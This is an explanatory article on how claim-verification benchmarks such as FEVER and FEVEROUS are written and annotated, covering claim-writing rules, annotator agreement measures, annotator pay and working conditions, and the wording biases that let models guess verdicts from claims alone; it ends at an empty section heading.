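# Writing and annotating claims for AI benchmarks: guidelines, pay and the treatment of annotators

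## How benchmark claims are written and who is paid to write them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, which developers use to compare models. In a claim benchmark, each item is a claim, a single factual sentence that a reader can check against evidence. The model receives a claim, searches a body of text such as Wikipedia for relevant sentences or table cells, and returns a verdict, usually supported, refuted, or not enough information (NEI). Under strict scoring, a correct verdict earns no credit if it rests on the wrong evidence. Research teams and companies, known in the field as requesters, commission annotators to write the claims, mark the evidence and choose the correct verdicts, often for tens of thousands of claims. Because this work produces the answer key, annotators' mistakes lead to errors in the scores.

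*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from its dataset, the claim that the Rodney King riots happened in "the most populous county in the USA". Claim writers worked from a sampled Wikipedia sentence and the opening sentences of the pages it linked to. A sentence placing the riots in Los Angeles County, plus the first line of the county's own page, would have given a writer everything needed for this claim. A second annotator, who knew which page the claim concerned but not which sentence the writer had started from, then had to find the evidence. Labelling the claim as supported required both a sentence from the riots page naming the county and one from the county's page giving its population rank.

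A writer who labelled her own claim would mostly be reporting what she meant. She knows which sentence she started from and whether she altered it, so she has little reason to look for other evidence. The second annotator has to search for it, and FEVER's annotators accepted more than one sentence as evidence for 31.75% of the claims. These extra sentences matter because a model loses marks when it finds good evidence that the answer key lacks. The second annotator is also the first person to read the claim without its source sentence in view. FEVER's checkers flagged 6.63% of the claims as too vague or ambiguous, and the team dropped them.

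### Three ways for a claim to be unclear

A claim called "vague" may have any of several faults, and the fix depends on the fault. Some claims are impossible to verify with the evidence allowed. Others can be read in two ways, or lose or change their meaning when taken out of their original text.

The claim "Shakira is Canadian" has one obvious meaning and needs no context. Thorne and colleagues told their annotators not to mark it refuted based on a sentence calling her a Colombian singer, because people can have two citizenships. Without more explicit evidence, the verdict is NEI (not enough info). Another source might well settle the claim, but no source could settle an opinion about her singing.

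*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives an example of a sentence with two readings: "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B". It could mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies, or one field at each. If the surrounding text mentions that Company A builds solar panels and Company B cuts farms' water use, most readers will settle on the second reading. If the text only praises both companies as environmental pioneers, readers can't tell which meaning is intended, and Claimify, the extraction system that Metropolitansky and Larson built at Microsoft Research, discards the whole sentence.

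The remaining property is that a claim makes sense on its own. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) sets two conditions for a rewritten sentence. A reader must be able to interpret it with no context, and it must be true in exactly the circumstances in which the original, read in context, was true. In an example from a page on Croatia at the football World Cup, "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final" fails the first condition until an editor names the team and adds "in the FIFA World Cup". Only about 30% of sentences in the paper's Wikipedia sample could stand alone as they were, and annotators judged that small edits could not fix roughly 10%. An earlier pilot had found that news and literary text were harder to work with than Wikipedia.

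A claim that fails to stand alone is easy to confuse with one that has two readings. "David Beckham was with United" looks ambiguous because United could be the football club or the airline, but FEVER's annotators knew that the claim came from Beckham's page and could resolve it at once. One way to tell the faults apart is to put the source text back. If the doubt disappears, the claim failed to stand alone; otherwise it has two readings.

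To make claims understandable on their own, FEVER's guidelines require annotators to name the entity rather than use pronouns or stand-ins such as "the country". This rule excludes "their" in the Croatia claim but allows "John Smith supports government regulations", which Metropolitansky and Larson imagine someone extracting from a report of a podcast about electric vehicles. The claim seems complete, yet a fact-checker could find Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare and call it false, although nothing in the original sentence was wrong. To test whether missing context matters, Metropolitansky and Larson therefore propose writing the fullest version of the claim, gathering evidence for both versions separately, and checking whether the verdicts differ. By that test, "The court helped secure Bush's presidency" needs no added context, because only one court fits. The test works well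 for comparing extraction systems but is less useful to an annotator writing a claim, because it reveals the problem only after someone has done the fact-check.

Claimify checks for verifiable content, then for ambiguity, and then writes standalone claims. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also checks for verifiable content first, but it handles ambiguity and standalone wording in a single rewriting step, so the output has less information about why a sentence was rejected.

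### Measuring agreement

Checkers make mistakes and judgment calls, so requesters have several annotators label the same claims and count how often they match. The raw count overstates reliability. Two people who mark most claims supported will match often even if neither reads a word. Cohen's kappa subtracts the matches that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

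Suppose Ana and Ben label the same 100 claims.

| | Ben: supported | Ben: refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: supported | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Ana: refuted | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Two annotators match on 80 of 100 claims, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each chooses "supported" 70% of the time, so they would match by chance at a rate of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If both had split their labels evenly and still matched on 80, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60. Because kappa depends on the mix of labels, comparing it between datasets is risky.

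Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it can be calculated when some labels are missing. Metropolitansky and Larson used alpha to measure agreement among three annotators deciding whether sentences contained a factual claim. It rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one, after the annotators had discussed their disagreements.

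A rise like that shows that annotators are learning to apply the same rule in the same way. Kappa and alpha don't measure whether they apply it correctly. Two annotators who both refute "Shakira is Canadian" because of the sentence describing her as a Colombian singer agree perfectly, but both have broken FEVER's guidelines. Catching such errors requires comparing labels directly with the evidence and guidelines, as Thorne and colleagues did by hand for a sample.

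### Who hires the annotators

Some teams employ annotators themselves. *FairI Tales* (2025), a benchmark of bias and stereotypes in Indian contexts, paid its annotators a monthly salary based on their qualifications and experience. In this arrangement, the employer sets the rate. Annotators normally redo a poor batch of labels on paid time, and complaints go to a supervisor or the institution.

Other teams pay a contractor, a company that recruits, manages and pays the annotators. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real-world claims, spent €40,835 on annotators from the Australian company Appen and relied on Appen's guarantees of fair pay. *FEVEROUS* (2021), a claim dataset that draws on Wikipedia's text and tables, likewise cites its contractor's code of ethics, which covers fair pay and feedback mechanisms. The requester agrees a price with the contractor, and the contractor decides how much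 of it reaches the annotator. The requester can send back bad work, but the contractor's terms determine whether the annotator loses money as a result, and complaints go to the contractor. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) harshly criticises technology firms for imposing strict standards on the work while escaping responsibility for the wages.

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) describes a contractor in Buenos Aires that gave its roughly 200 workers steady salaries and benefits, which is unusual in the trade. The workers still complained of low pay, fixed shifts and a ban on working from home. Machine-learning practitioners interviewed for *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) all considered outsourcing companies more expensive than platforms and better in quality, though nobody measured this.

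On an open platform, the requester posts tasks directly to whoever has signed up. The best known, Amazon Mechanical Turk, launched in late 2005 and once had more than 500,000 registered workers, according to *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) by Kauffman, a former worker on the platform. It shut permanently on September 30, 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Closure FAQs*, 2026), but its rules still matter for anyone reading the older datasets that came from it. Requesters set the reward, and only they could approve or reject the work. Under Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, a rejection cancelled the payment and required "good cause", but Amazon declined any responsibility for resolving disputes. The remedy in Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* was a form for writing to the requester, so in practice requesters decided for themselves whether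 they had good cause.

On Prolific, a platform for research studies, researchers set the pay, which must be at least £6 or $8 an hour. Prolific recommends at least £9 or $12. Its *How do I reject or return a submission?* requires researchers to reject submissions one at a time, with a reason, and limits how many they can reject in each study. A participant who objects must first write to the researcher. Under *What do I do if my study was rejected?*, a participant who has no satisfactory answer after seven days can appeal to Prolific's staff, who can overturn the rejection, though payment does not always follow. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) recommends that platforms limit rejections, count working time fairly and mediate disputes, and Prolific's written policies include some version of all three.

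Invited experts usually deal only with the research team. For *MedFabric* (2026), a test of whether models can detect fabricated medical statements, the team sent cold emails to people with biomedical training and paid three of them $50 an hour. The team set that rate and judged the work. It sought no ethics review, so the obvious place to take a complaint was the team itself. A single dataset can also combine different arrangements. *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024) reports €12.52 an hour for in-house annotators and £9 for workers on Prolific.

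### Hours, pieces and prizes

The requester bears the cost of slow work under hourly pay, while the annotator bears it under a piece rate, a fixed sum per finished item. A prize shifts more of the cost to annotators because it pays only for the best entries. If the best 20 of 1,000 submitted questions win $500 each, the average payment is $10 a question, but 980 of the questions earn nothing.

Requesters often quote a piece rate as an hourly one, which is accurate only if they estimate the working time correctly. *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025) paid freelancers from the marketplace Upwork $5 for a batch of 40 items and reported this as $10 an hour, based on an estimate that a batch took at most half an hour. If a batch took an hour, the rate would be $5 an hour. Prolific recalculates the rate from the median time participants actually take and presses researchers to make up any shortfall below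 its minimum. Even so, up to half the participants are slower than the median and earn less than the displayed rate.

Researchers usually estimate how long a task takes by running a small pilot. Oppenlaender, Abbas and Gadiraju (2023), in *The State of Pilot Study Reporting in Crowdsourcing*, reviewed 171 articles and found that researchers seldom compensate workers when the estimate proves too low, a mistake the three admit they have made themselves. Some teams pay extra for trial work. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) reports €28 an hour for a 15-minute qualification task, twice the rate for the main job.

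What an annotator really earns depends on all the time the work takes:

effective hourly pay = (pay for accepted items + bonuses and prizes) / (hours on accepted, rejected and abandoned items + hours of unpaid search and training)

Suppose a requester offers $0.50 per claim and a claim takes three minutes to write, which comes to $10 an hour. An annotator writes 200 claims in ten hours, but the requester rejects 20 of them, so she receives $90, or $9 an hour. She also spent an hour and a half looking for tasks, an hour on an unpaid training test and half an hour on a task she gave up. Including that time, she worked 13 hours and earned $6.92 an hour.

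In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017) calculated hourly earnings from the records of a browser plugin, which logged when 2,676 workers accepted, submitted or gave up 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. Adding up the time per task counts some minutes twice, because workers often accept several tasks at once to secure them, and it leaves out the gaps between tasks. The team therefore tried three methods, two of which merged tasks into working sessions. The median worker earned between $1.77 and $2.11 an hour depending on the method, and about 4% averaged more than the US minimum wage of $7.25. Workers chose to install the plugin, so the sample wasn't random, but a separate study cited in *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) also found that counting unpaid work lowered median pay on the platform substantially,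 from $3.76 to $2.83.

In Hara and colleagues' records, the biggest loss came from abandoned tasks, which took up nearly a third of all logged working time. Rejected work took up under 1% of the time on tasks with a known outcome, but the plugin captured the outcome for only about 30% of tasks. A rejection could do far more harm than the loss of the fee, because a low approval rate shut workers out of later jobs. Workers may have abandoned some tasks to protect their approval rate.

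## FEVER: fifty trained annotators rewriting Wikipedia sentences

An outside annotation service recruited and managed FEVER's team of 50 annotators, who did not pick up tasks one at a time from a marketplace. Thorne and colleagues, at the University of Sheffield and Amazon, trained the team themselves or had experienced annotators do so. The team produced 185,445 claims by extracting facts from Wikipedia sentences and then altering them in set ways. The alterations supplied the false claims a benchmark needs, but they also left patterns in the wording that let a model guess many verdicts without reading any evidence.

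### Claims from a sentence and its links

The interface showed each claim writer a random sentence from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. Writers then wrote one or more true claims about the page's subject, each covering a single fact. They could also use the opening sentences of linked pages, which the interface displayed as a "dictionary". This was a compromise between limiting writers to the original sentence, which would have made most claims near copies that a model could check by matching words, and letting them add whatever they knew, which would have produced many claims that could not be verified or refuted using Wikipedia.

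One example in the guidelines starts from a sentence listing India's neighbours. A writer could count them and claim that "India borders 6 countries", or look up China in the dictionary and claim that India shares a border with the world's most populous country. A model can verify the second claim only by combining two pages. The dictionary's definition of tundra, combined with a sentence about Canada's forest and tundra, led to the claim "In some areas of Canada, it is difficult for trees to grow".

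The guidelines warned writers that some of the Wikipedia text might be wrong and told them not to check it. A "supported" verdict therefore means only that the June 2017 version of Wikipedia supports the claim. Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels "true" and "false" because they did not consider Wikipedia the only source worth consulting.

### Six mutations

Writers then altered their claims, spending up to about a minute on each new version. Thorne and colleagues asked for six kinds of altered claim, which they called mutations. The guidelines illustrated all six with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK". The last column below shows what the original claim, if true, implies about each mutation.

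| Mutation | Example | Truth of the new claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. | True |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before. | False |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France. | Open |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. | Open |
| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London. | Open |
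| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU. | True (the UK was then a member) |

France counts as similar because it is also a country, while a dinner is a different kind of thing. For three of the six kinds of mutation, the original claim does not determine whether the new one is true, so a second annotator still had to look for evidence to label it. At this stage writers could also use their own knowledge, which the first-stage rules forbade, as long as the new claim could be checked against public information.

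Annotators had the most trouble with negation. In trials, most struggled to do more than insert "not" into the original. For a claim that Barack Obama toured the UK, "Barack Obama did not tour the UK" only adds the negation, while "Obama has never been to the UK before" contradicts the claim in different words. If most false claims contain "not", a model can learn to answer "refuted" whenever the word appears.

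Thorne and colleagues added many more examples, gave writers a diagram showing which things counted as similar, and redesigned the interface to show all six kinds of mutation at once. The new interface highlighted any mutation that contained "not", to discourage writers from relying on the word, but they could avoid the highlighting by using another stock phrase, such as "failed to" or "refused to".

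### The team, its rules and its pay

Two annotators worked with Thorne and colleagues during the interface's development, and their suggestions went into the guidelines. The eventual team had 50 members, all native speakers of US English, and 25 of them only wrote claims.

After work began, annotators discussed hard cases as a group and, after consulting the organisers, added eleven rules of their own. They agreed to flag claims containing "many", "several" or "famous" as ambiguous. They counted someone who had won five Academy Awards as having also won three. They distinguished actors from their characters, so a claim that Tom Cruise took part in a heist in *Mission: Impossible 3* would be wrong. The claim that Neil Armstrong "is an astronaut" could stand because the dataset ignores tense, but the claim that he "was an astronaut in 2013" was refuted because he was dead by then. The last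 rule was to flag anything about death, large recent disasters, or controversial religious and social statements.

Someone doing a single task on an open platform would have had little chance to raise the Tom Cruise problem, let alone settle it for everyone else. Thorne and colleagues report that most feedback was very positive and that annotators found the work engaging and challenging, though this account comes from the people who commissioned the work.

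The FEVER paper gives no pay rate or total cost, and does not mention the annotation service or whether annotators were paid by the hour or by the claim. Mittal's announcement of the dataset's release, *Amazon and University of Sheffield Researchers Make Large-Scale Fact Extraction and Verification*, gives no pay details either.

At the guidelines' one minute to write a claim and recommended maximum of two to three minutes to label it, 185,445 claims would take roughly 9,300 to 12,400 hours, excluding training, repeated labels and discarded claims. The annotators' earnings can't be calculated from these hours without a pay rate. The missing pay terms also make it unclear how much pressure the time advice put on annotators, since exceeding the recommended times would lower hourly earnings on a piece rate but not on an hourly wage.

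### How good the labels were

The second annotators screened the claims written by the first. They flagged 6.63% as vague or ambiguous, found typos in 2.11% and skipped 1.01%. One of the excluded claims was "Sons of Anarchy premiered", which a writer had produced by making a claim about the television series so general that it contained almost no information.

Thorne and colleagues had five annotators label each of 7,506 claims, 4% of the total, to measure agreement on verdicts. Fleiss's kappa was 0.6841, which they compared with the 0.7 reported for SNLI, an earlier dataset whose annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another. FEVER's annotators had a harder job because they also had to find the evidence.

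To check the evidence, expert "super-annotators" went through 1% of the data with no suggested time limit, searching all of Wikipedia for every sentence that could count. They also selected 95.42% of the evidence that ordinary annotators had chosen (precision), while the ordinary annotators had found 72.36% of the evidence that the experts selected (recall). Much of the shortfall in recall came from claims such as "Akshay Kumar is an actor", for which a super-annotator added 34 sentences, mostly entries from his list of films, although annotators could correctly stop after one or two.

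Even so, such gaps can lower models' scores. Thorne and colleagues examined 961 cases that their own system had failed and found that in 21.85% it had retrieved evidence that the annotators had not recorded. After the first public competition on the dataset, volunteers from the competing teams and three organisers began judging the evidence that the systems had returned. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) reports 1,003 such judgments on 618 of the 18,846 claims that at least one system had got wrong.

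Finally, Thorne and colleagues checked 227 finished examples themselves and judged 91.2% fully correct. Only four had the wrong verdict, and about 3% were faulty claims that nobody had flagged. The most common problem was too little evidence for a correct verdict.

### When evidence refutes a claim

Thorne and colleagues adopted the strict rule on refutation in response to that fault. They asked annotators to err on the side of caution, so a sentence saying that Shakira is Colombian leaves the claim "Shakira is Canadian" labelled NEI, whereas a sentence saying that Canada had denied her citizenship would refute it. More generally, evidence for a different answer refutes a claim only if there can be just one answer. A person has one place of birth, so a sentence naming another town refutes a claim about where that person was born.

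The annotators' own rules applied the same logic to careers. An article that introduced someone as an actor did not refute the claim that he was a lawyer. To refute the claim that someone appeared in a film, an annotator needed evidence that the person was born after the film's release or debuted at least a few years after it.

The rule keeps annotators from filling gaps with their own assumptions, and it is still in use. *LLMpedia* (2026), which has a language model write an encyclopedia and then checks its facts, gives the same rule to the model that does the checking. Without it, the checker treats facts missing from the evidence as false, which inflates the error count.

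However, applying the rule takes judgment. *HoVer* (2020), a dataset of claims that require several pieces of evidence, gives the example "Christian Bale starred in a 2010 movie directed by an American director". Evidence that one of Bale's 2010 films had an English director seems to contradict the claim, but Bale could have made another film that year with an American. *HoVer* describes the line between "refuted" and NEI as subjective and groups both under "not supported".

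FEVER's annotators did not always follow the rule either. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020) illustrates the "refuted" label with the claim "Rogue appears in Canadian comic books". The evidence describes Rogue as a superhero in American comics from Marvel. A character can appear in the comics of two countries, so by the reasoning used for Shakira, the label should be NEI.

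The strict rule probably also affected which verdict each type of mutation received. Evidence that Obama toured the UK cannot refute "Barack Obama visited France". An annotator would need a sentence that rules out France, and Wikipedia rarely lists the countries someone has not visited. But "Obama has never been to the UK before" is refuted by the sentence it came from. Many substitutions would therefore be labelled NEI, leaving negations as a larger share of the refuted claims. Nobody appears to have measured this, but it would have strengthened the link between negative wording and the "refuted" label that researchers found a year later.

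### Guessing the verdict without evidence

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, a language model from Google, as a claim-only baseline, meaning it was given each claim but none of the evidence. It scored 61.7% on FEVER's development set, where the three verdicts are equally common and giving the same answer every time would score 33.3%. NSMN, the leading system from the FEVER competition, was given the evidence and scored only eight points higher.

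BERT had been trained on Wikipedia, so it might have memorized some of the facts. To test this, Schuster and colleagues trained an older type of model, InferSent, with random word vectors, which gave it no initial information about word meanings. It still reached 54.1%, compared with 57.3% when the vectors contained some knowledge of the world. Most of the advantage over guessing therefore came from patterns in FEVER's claims.

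They located these patterns by ranking two-word phrases by local mutual information:

LMI(phrase, verdict) = p(phrase, verdict) × log[p(verdict | phrase) / p(verdict)]

The first factor measures how often the phrase and the verdict occur together, and the second how far the phrase raises the chance of that verdict above its usual level. A phrase that appears once, in a refuted claim, predicts its verdict perfectly but gets a tiny score because it is so rare. These were among the ten highest-ranked phrases for "refuted":

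| Phrase | Refuted, training set | Refuted, development set |
|---|---|---|
| did not | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 88% | 96% |
| incapable (of) being | 89% | 96% |
| unable to | 88% | 95% |
| *All claims* | *20%* | *33%* |

"Did not" tops the ranking, so the redesigned interface had not eliminated plain negations. Most of the other entries are what a writer might use to negate a sentence without "not", and they make for odd claims. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) were still testing a fact-checking system on the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. Hardly anyone would write that unless asked to make a true sentence false.

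Supported claims also had give-away phrases, including "at least" and "person who", which seem to come from the instruction to make a claim more general. These phrases were less reliable. In the training set, 90% of the uses of "person who" were in supported claims, but in the development set only 61% were.

### The symmetric test set

To find out how much models depended on such phrases, Schuster and colleagues built a test in which the claim alone gives nothing away. They took a claim and its evidence from FEVER and wrote a second pair with the same verdict but the opposite facts. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs:

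| | Evidence: Tim Roth is "an English actor and director" | Evidence: Tim Roth is "an American actor and director" |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim: "Tim Roth is an English actor"** | Supported (original) | Refuted |
| **Claim: "Tim Roth is an American actor"** | Refuted | Supported (new) |

Every claim now appears once as supported and once as refuted, so a model that ignores the evidence can get only half of them right. The team built 956 pairs this way from 239 originals. Two people labelled 285 random pairs and agreed with the intended verdicts 94% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88.

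Models trained on FEVER scored much lower on the symmetric set than on the supported and refuted claims of the ordinary development set. NSMN fell from 81.8% to 58.7%, ESIM from 80.8% to 55.9%, and BERT, now given the evidence, from 86.2% to 58.3%.

Give-away phrases may not explain the whole drop. Much of the new evidence is invented and contradicts well-known facts, such as a passage in which Aristotle never visits Athens, so a model that has memorised the facts may answer wrongly. The symmetric set also conflicts with FEVER's guidelines when it labels "Tim Roth is an American actor" as refuted by evidence that he is English. Under the strict rule, the label should be NEI, as for Shakira, so a model that had learned FEVER's rule could be marked wrong for applying it. However, the two people who checked the pairs could also have answered NEI, and they rarely disagreed with the set's labels.

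Schuster and colleagues considered a large symmetric training set too expensive to write, so they adjusted the training instead, giving extra weight to claims that contained a give-away phrase but did not have its usual verdict, such as a supported claim with "did not". This raised BERT's score on the symmetric set by 3.3 points, to 61.6%, and lowered its score on the ordinary one by 1.6 points. A method in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) gained 9.8 points over ordinary training. The best result in a comparison in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) was only 66.25%, so better training recovered only part of the accuracy lost because of how the claims were written.

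Models nevertheless score higher on FEVER when they can read the evidence. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 61.5% from the claim alone and 88.93% with the evidence. But high accuracy does not prove that a model has used the evidence. In *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), models with access to the claim's wording had an ordinary accuracy of about 84%, yet they tended to keep their original verdict when researchers swapped the evidence and left the claim unchanged.

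*Elastic weight consolidation* attributes the bias in FEVER to its invented claims and considers the problem worse there than in datasets of naturally occurring claims. But models can sometimes predict the verdict on real claims from the claim alone, too. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, ran claim-only baselines on four other datasets. On ClimateCheck, whose claims come from social media, a claim-only model had the highest accuracy, 61.8%, partly because the systems that searched for evidence often retrieved misleading passages.

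## FEVEROUS: rules for a verifiable, unambiguous claim

All four of FEVER's creators worked on its successor, *FEVEROUS*, whose annotators wrote 87,026 claims from March to May 2021. Evidence could now come from almost any part of a Wikipedia page, including tables and lists, not only the introduction. Claims averaged 25.3 words, up from 9.4 in FEVER. A longer claim can more easily include a vague word or an unclear name, and FEVEROUS has stricter writing rules than FEVER. The team checked during the work whether the wording of claims revealed their verdicts, as it had in FEVER.

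### Three claims from each highlight

Each writer started from a "highlight", either four consecutive sentences or a table of 5 to 50 rows, taken from anywhere in a random Wikipedia page. The team used each page only once, to keep claims from being too similar, and showed writers twice as many tables as text passages. Writers could skip unsuitable highlights. For each of the others, they wrote three claims, which took 373 seconds on average, or about two minutes per claim.

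The first claim could use only the highlight and its titles and headings. It had to combine at least two of the sentences or, where possible, several cells of the table, for instance by comparing or counting them. The interface specified whether the claim should be true or false, with equal numbers of each, because writers strongly tended to write true ones.

The second claim had to add something from outside the highlight. The interface randomly specified whether this should come from the same page or from other pages. In one of the guidelines' examples, the first claim names Luke Summerfield as the player with the most assists at the football club Shrewsbury Town in 2013. The second says, without naming him, that the player with the most assists also played for Liverpool, so a checker has to identify him before looking up his career.

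For the third claim, the writer altered one of the first two using a mutation that the interface picked. The guidelines illustrate the mutations with the claim "John E. Moss was a politician of the US Democratic party."

| Mutation | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negate | 30% | John E. Moss has never ran for office. |
| Substitute an entity | 30% | John E. Moss was a politician of the US Republican Party. |
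| Make more specific | 15% | (adds "for California's 3rd congressional district") |
| Make more general | 15% | John E. Moss was a US American politician. |
| Paraphrase | 10% | John E. Moss was a US American politician of the Democratic party. |

About a third of the claims were of this third type, so negations made up roughly a tenth of the dataset. Many other false claims were among the first claims, half of which had to be false. A writer can make a claim about a table false by changing a number, without using "did not" or "failed to". For example, one refuted claim gives an Italian politician 57,119 votes, while Wikipedia's table gives him 61,819.

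Writers chose whether the second and third claims were true, but the guidelines asked them to aim for similar numbers of true and false claims. In the finished dataset, 56% of claims are labelled supported, 39% refuted and 5% NEI (not enough information).

### The writing rules

The guidelines explain most of their rules with pairs of rejected and accepted sentences, some of which are shortened here.

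| Rule | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Objective and publicly verifiable | John Lennon was a more popular musician than Tommy Moore. | John Lennon's discography sold twice as many box sets as Tommy Moore in 1997. |
| No vague quantities or speculation | The Olympic Games have rarely taken place in Europe. | The Olympic Games were held three times in Europe. |
| A stated scope | Michael Ballack scored the most goals. | Michael Ballack scored the most goals in the Bundesliga 2004/2005 season. |
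| No figures of speech | Mary Lamb owned five sheep with fleece as black as coal. | Mary Lamb owned five sheep with black fleece. |
| No pronouns | He played most of his football career for Chelsea. | Didier Drogba played most of his football career for Chelsea. |
| No contemporary politics | In 1974 Turkey had landed 30,000 troops on Cyprus and captured Kyrenia. | (none: skip the page) |
| No private knowledge | (no example) | (no example) |

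The ban on subjective claims keeps out opinions that no evidence could settle. Two people can agree on every sales figure and still disagree about whether Lennon was more popular. But the accepted sentence makes a different claim from the rejected one, because a more popular musician can sell fewer box sets. In a second pair, about Yadollah Royaee's *Sea Songs*, the accepted sentence is closer to the original. It changes "rich in symbolism" to "contains symbolism" and drops "deeply" before "inspired by Persian mysticism".

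The same rule requires claims to be publicly verifiable. This excludes claims that no public source could settle, such as one about a stranger's private thoughts. Claims that Wikipedia leaves open are still allowed, and the dataset needs some of them for its NEI verdicts. The rule is hard for writers to apply because they have to guess what information is public. For example, the number of box sets sold in 1997 can be checked only if someone published it, even though sales figures sound checkable.

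FEVER's annotators had already started work when they decided to flag words such as "many" and "several". FEVEROUS banned indeterminate quantities from the outset, along with hedges such as "might be", because two checkers can agree on the facts but disagree about what counts as "rarely". As a result, models get no practice with a very common way of talking. Exact numbers can still be ambiguous. London alone has hosted the Olympics three times, so the accepted sentence is true if it means "at least three times" and false if it means "exactly three". FEVER's annotators would have chosen the first reading, under their rule about Academy Awards.

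The scope rule prevents one checker from supporting the Ballack claim with one season's table while another refutes it with a different season's. It also makes the claim more work to check. To establish that someone scored the most goals, the checker must compare him with everyone else, and the guidelines require her to select every cell in the relevant column as evidence.

Removing figures of speech such as "as black as coal" means the checker doesn't have to decide how literally to take them. It also makes the claims plainer than those in speeches or advertisements, so a high score on FEVEROUS is weak evidence that a model can handle figurative language.

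As in FEVER, writers had to name their subjects. This also makes the search easier, since for about 84% of claims, the title of a page with the evidence matched a word or phrase in the claim. But a name may not be enough. For one claim, "Evans signed with the Cincinnati Bengals", the checker had to search for pages containing that phrase until she found DeQuin Evans.

The Cyprus sentence breaks none of these rules. It gives a year, a number of troops and a captured town, all of which a reader could look up. The guidelines exclude it because they count wars from the Second World War onwards as contemporary politics, a topic they ban without giving a reason. One plausible reason is that the job included writing false claims, which could offend people or spread if they were about recent wars. The ban still leaves a gap in a dataset whose creators cite the growing volume of misleading claims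 as a reason for automated fact-checking. It was also applied loosely, or at least understood narrowly, since the politician with the wrong vote count is Roberto Fico of Italy's Five Star Movement, and the votes are from 2018.

The last rule was that writers should leave out their own knowledge and beliefs, because a checker using only Wikipedia might not find them there. For the second and third claims, writers could use general knowledge, such as that "the 90s" means 1990 to 1999. As in FEVER, writers did not have to correct Wikipedia's errors.

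*FEVEROUS* acknowledges that it also does not cover cherry-picking, in which someone takes true facts out of context to create a false impression. Rules that make each claim clear on its own don't help test whether a model can notice what the speaker left out.

### Would the claim mislead a reader?

A different annotator then checked each claim without seeing the writer's evidence or intended verdict. She could search all of Wikipedia and selected the sentences and table cells that determined the verdict. This took 165 seconds on average. The guidelines set a limit of ten minutes, after which she submitted whatever she had found with the verdict NEI. Some claims may therefore have been marked NEI because the evidence was hard to find, even though Wikipedia contained it.

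A supported claim needed evidence for every fact in it. The guidelines take the claim that the scientist Mary Lamb owned five sheep with black fleece, but used none of them in her experiments, and divide it into five facts:

1. A person named Mary Lamb exists.
2. She is a scientist.
3. She owned five sheep.
4. The sheep had black fleece.
5. She did not use them in her experiments.

Evidence against any one of these five facts refutes the claim, and the checker doesn't need to document the parts that are true. Supporting the claim is much harder, because she needs evidence for all five. If she has a 95% chance of finding the evidence for each fact, and the chances are independent, she will find all of it only 77% of the time. The fifth fact is especially hard to support, because an article would have to mention experiments that Lamb did not do.

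Under FEVER's strict rule on refutation, "Shakira is Canadian" was NEI (not enough info). FEVEROUS called this verdict "forced and unnatural" and told checkers to ask themselves instead: "Would you consider yourself misled by the claim given the evidence you found?" Someone who read that Shakira was Canadian, and then found an article that called her Colombian and mentioned no link to Canada, would probably feel misled, so in FEVEROUS the claim is refuted.

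The same question leads checkers to mark "Lamb owned five sheep" as refuted if an article says that her many animals included two hens and four sheep. The article doesn't rule out a fifth sheep, but most readers would expect it to give the full number. But if the claim is that Shakira was diagnosed with type II diabetes, and the evidence says only that she was diagnosed with diabetes at the age of ten, the verdict is NEI. The guidelines assume that a specialist would recognise the claim as false but that ordinary readers would not. Checkers also had to ignore anything they knew about how the claims were written, such as the likelihood that "Shakira is Canadian" was altered from "Shakira is Colombian".

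This change probably weakened the link between negative wording and refuted claims, because substitutions could now be refuted too. For example, evidence that Moss was a Democrat can refute the claim that he was a Republican. The share of NEI claims fell from 26% in FEVER to 5% in FEVEROUS, although other differences between the datasets may have contributed.

The drawback is that a verdict now depends on what a checker expects a Wikipedia article to mention, as *FEVEROUS* acknowledges. FEVER and FEVEROUS also give opposite answers to the same claim with the same evidence, which is a problem for anyone who trains a model on both. The FEVEROUS team trained its verdict model on a version of FEVER and then on FEVEROUS.

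### Evidence for "not enough information"

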